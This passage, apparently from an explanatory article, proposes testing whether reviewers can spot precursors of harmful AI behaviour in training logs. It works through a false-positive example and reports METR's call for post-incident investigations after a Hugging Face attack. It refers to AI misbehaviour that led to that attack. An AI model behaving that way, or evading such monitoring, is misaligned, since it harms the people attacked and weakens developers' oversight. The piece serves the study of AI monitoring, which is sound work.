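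Researchers could get a faster answer by testing whether people can recognise precursors without hindsight. They could collect logs from several developers, some from the weeks before a harmful event and others from ordinary periods, and have reviewers assess them without being told which are which. Suppose the reviewers flagged 8 of 10 runs that had led to harm and 50 of 1,000 that had not. They would have found most of the precursors, but only 8 of their 58 flags, or about 14%, would have been right. A company that paused every flagged run would stop about seven for each one heading for harm. Developers could weigh those pauses against the damage from an attack like the one in July.

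Investigations after harmful events could supply the rest of the evidence. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its causes. METR's review of the Hugging Face attack covered neither question. If investigators also recorded which warnings staff had received and how they responded, each case would show whether the missing step was noticing the failure, reporting it or acting on it.
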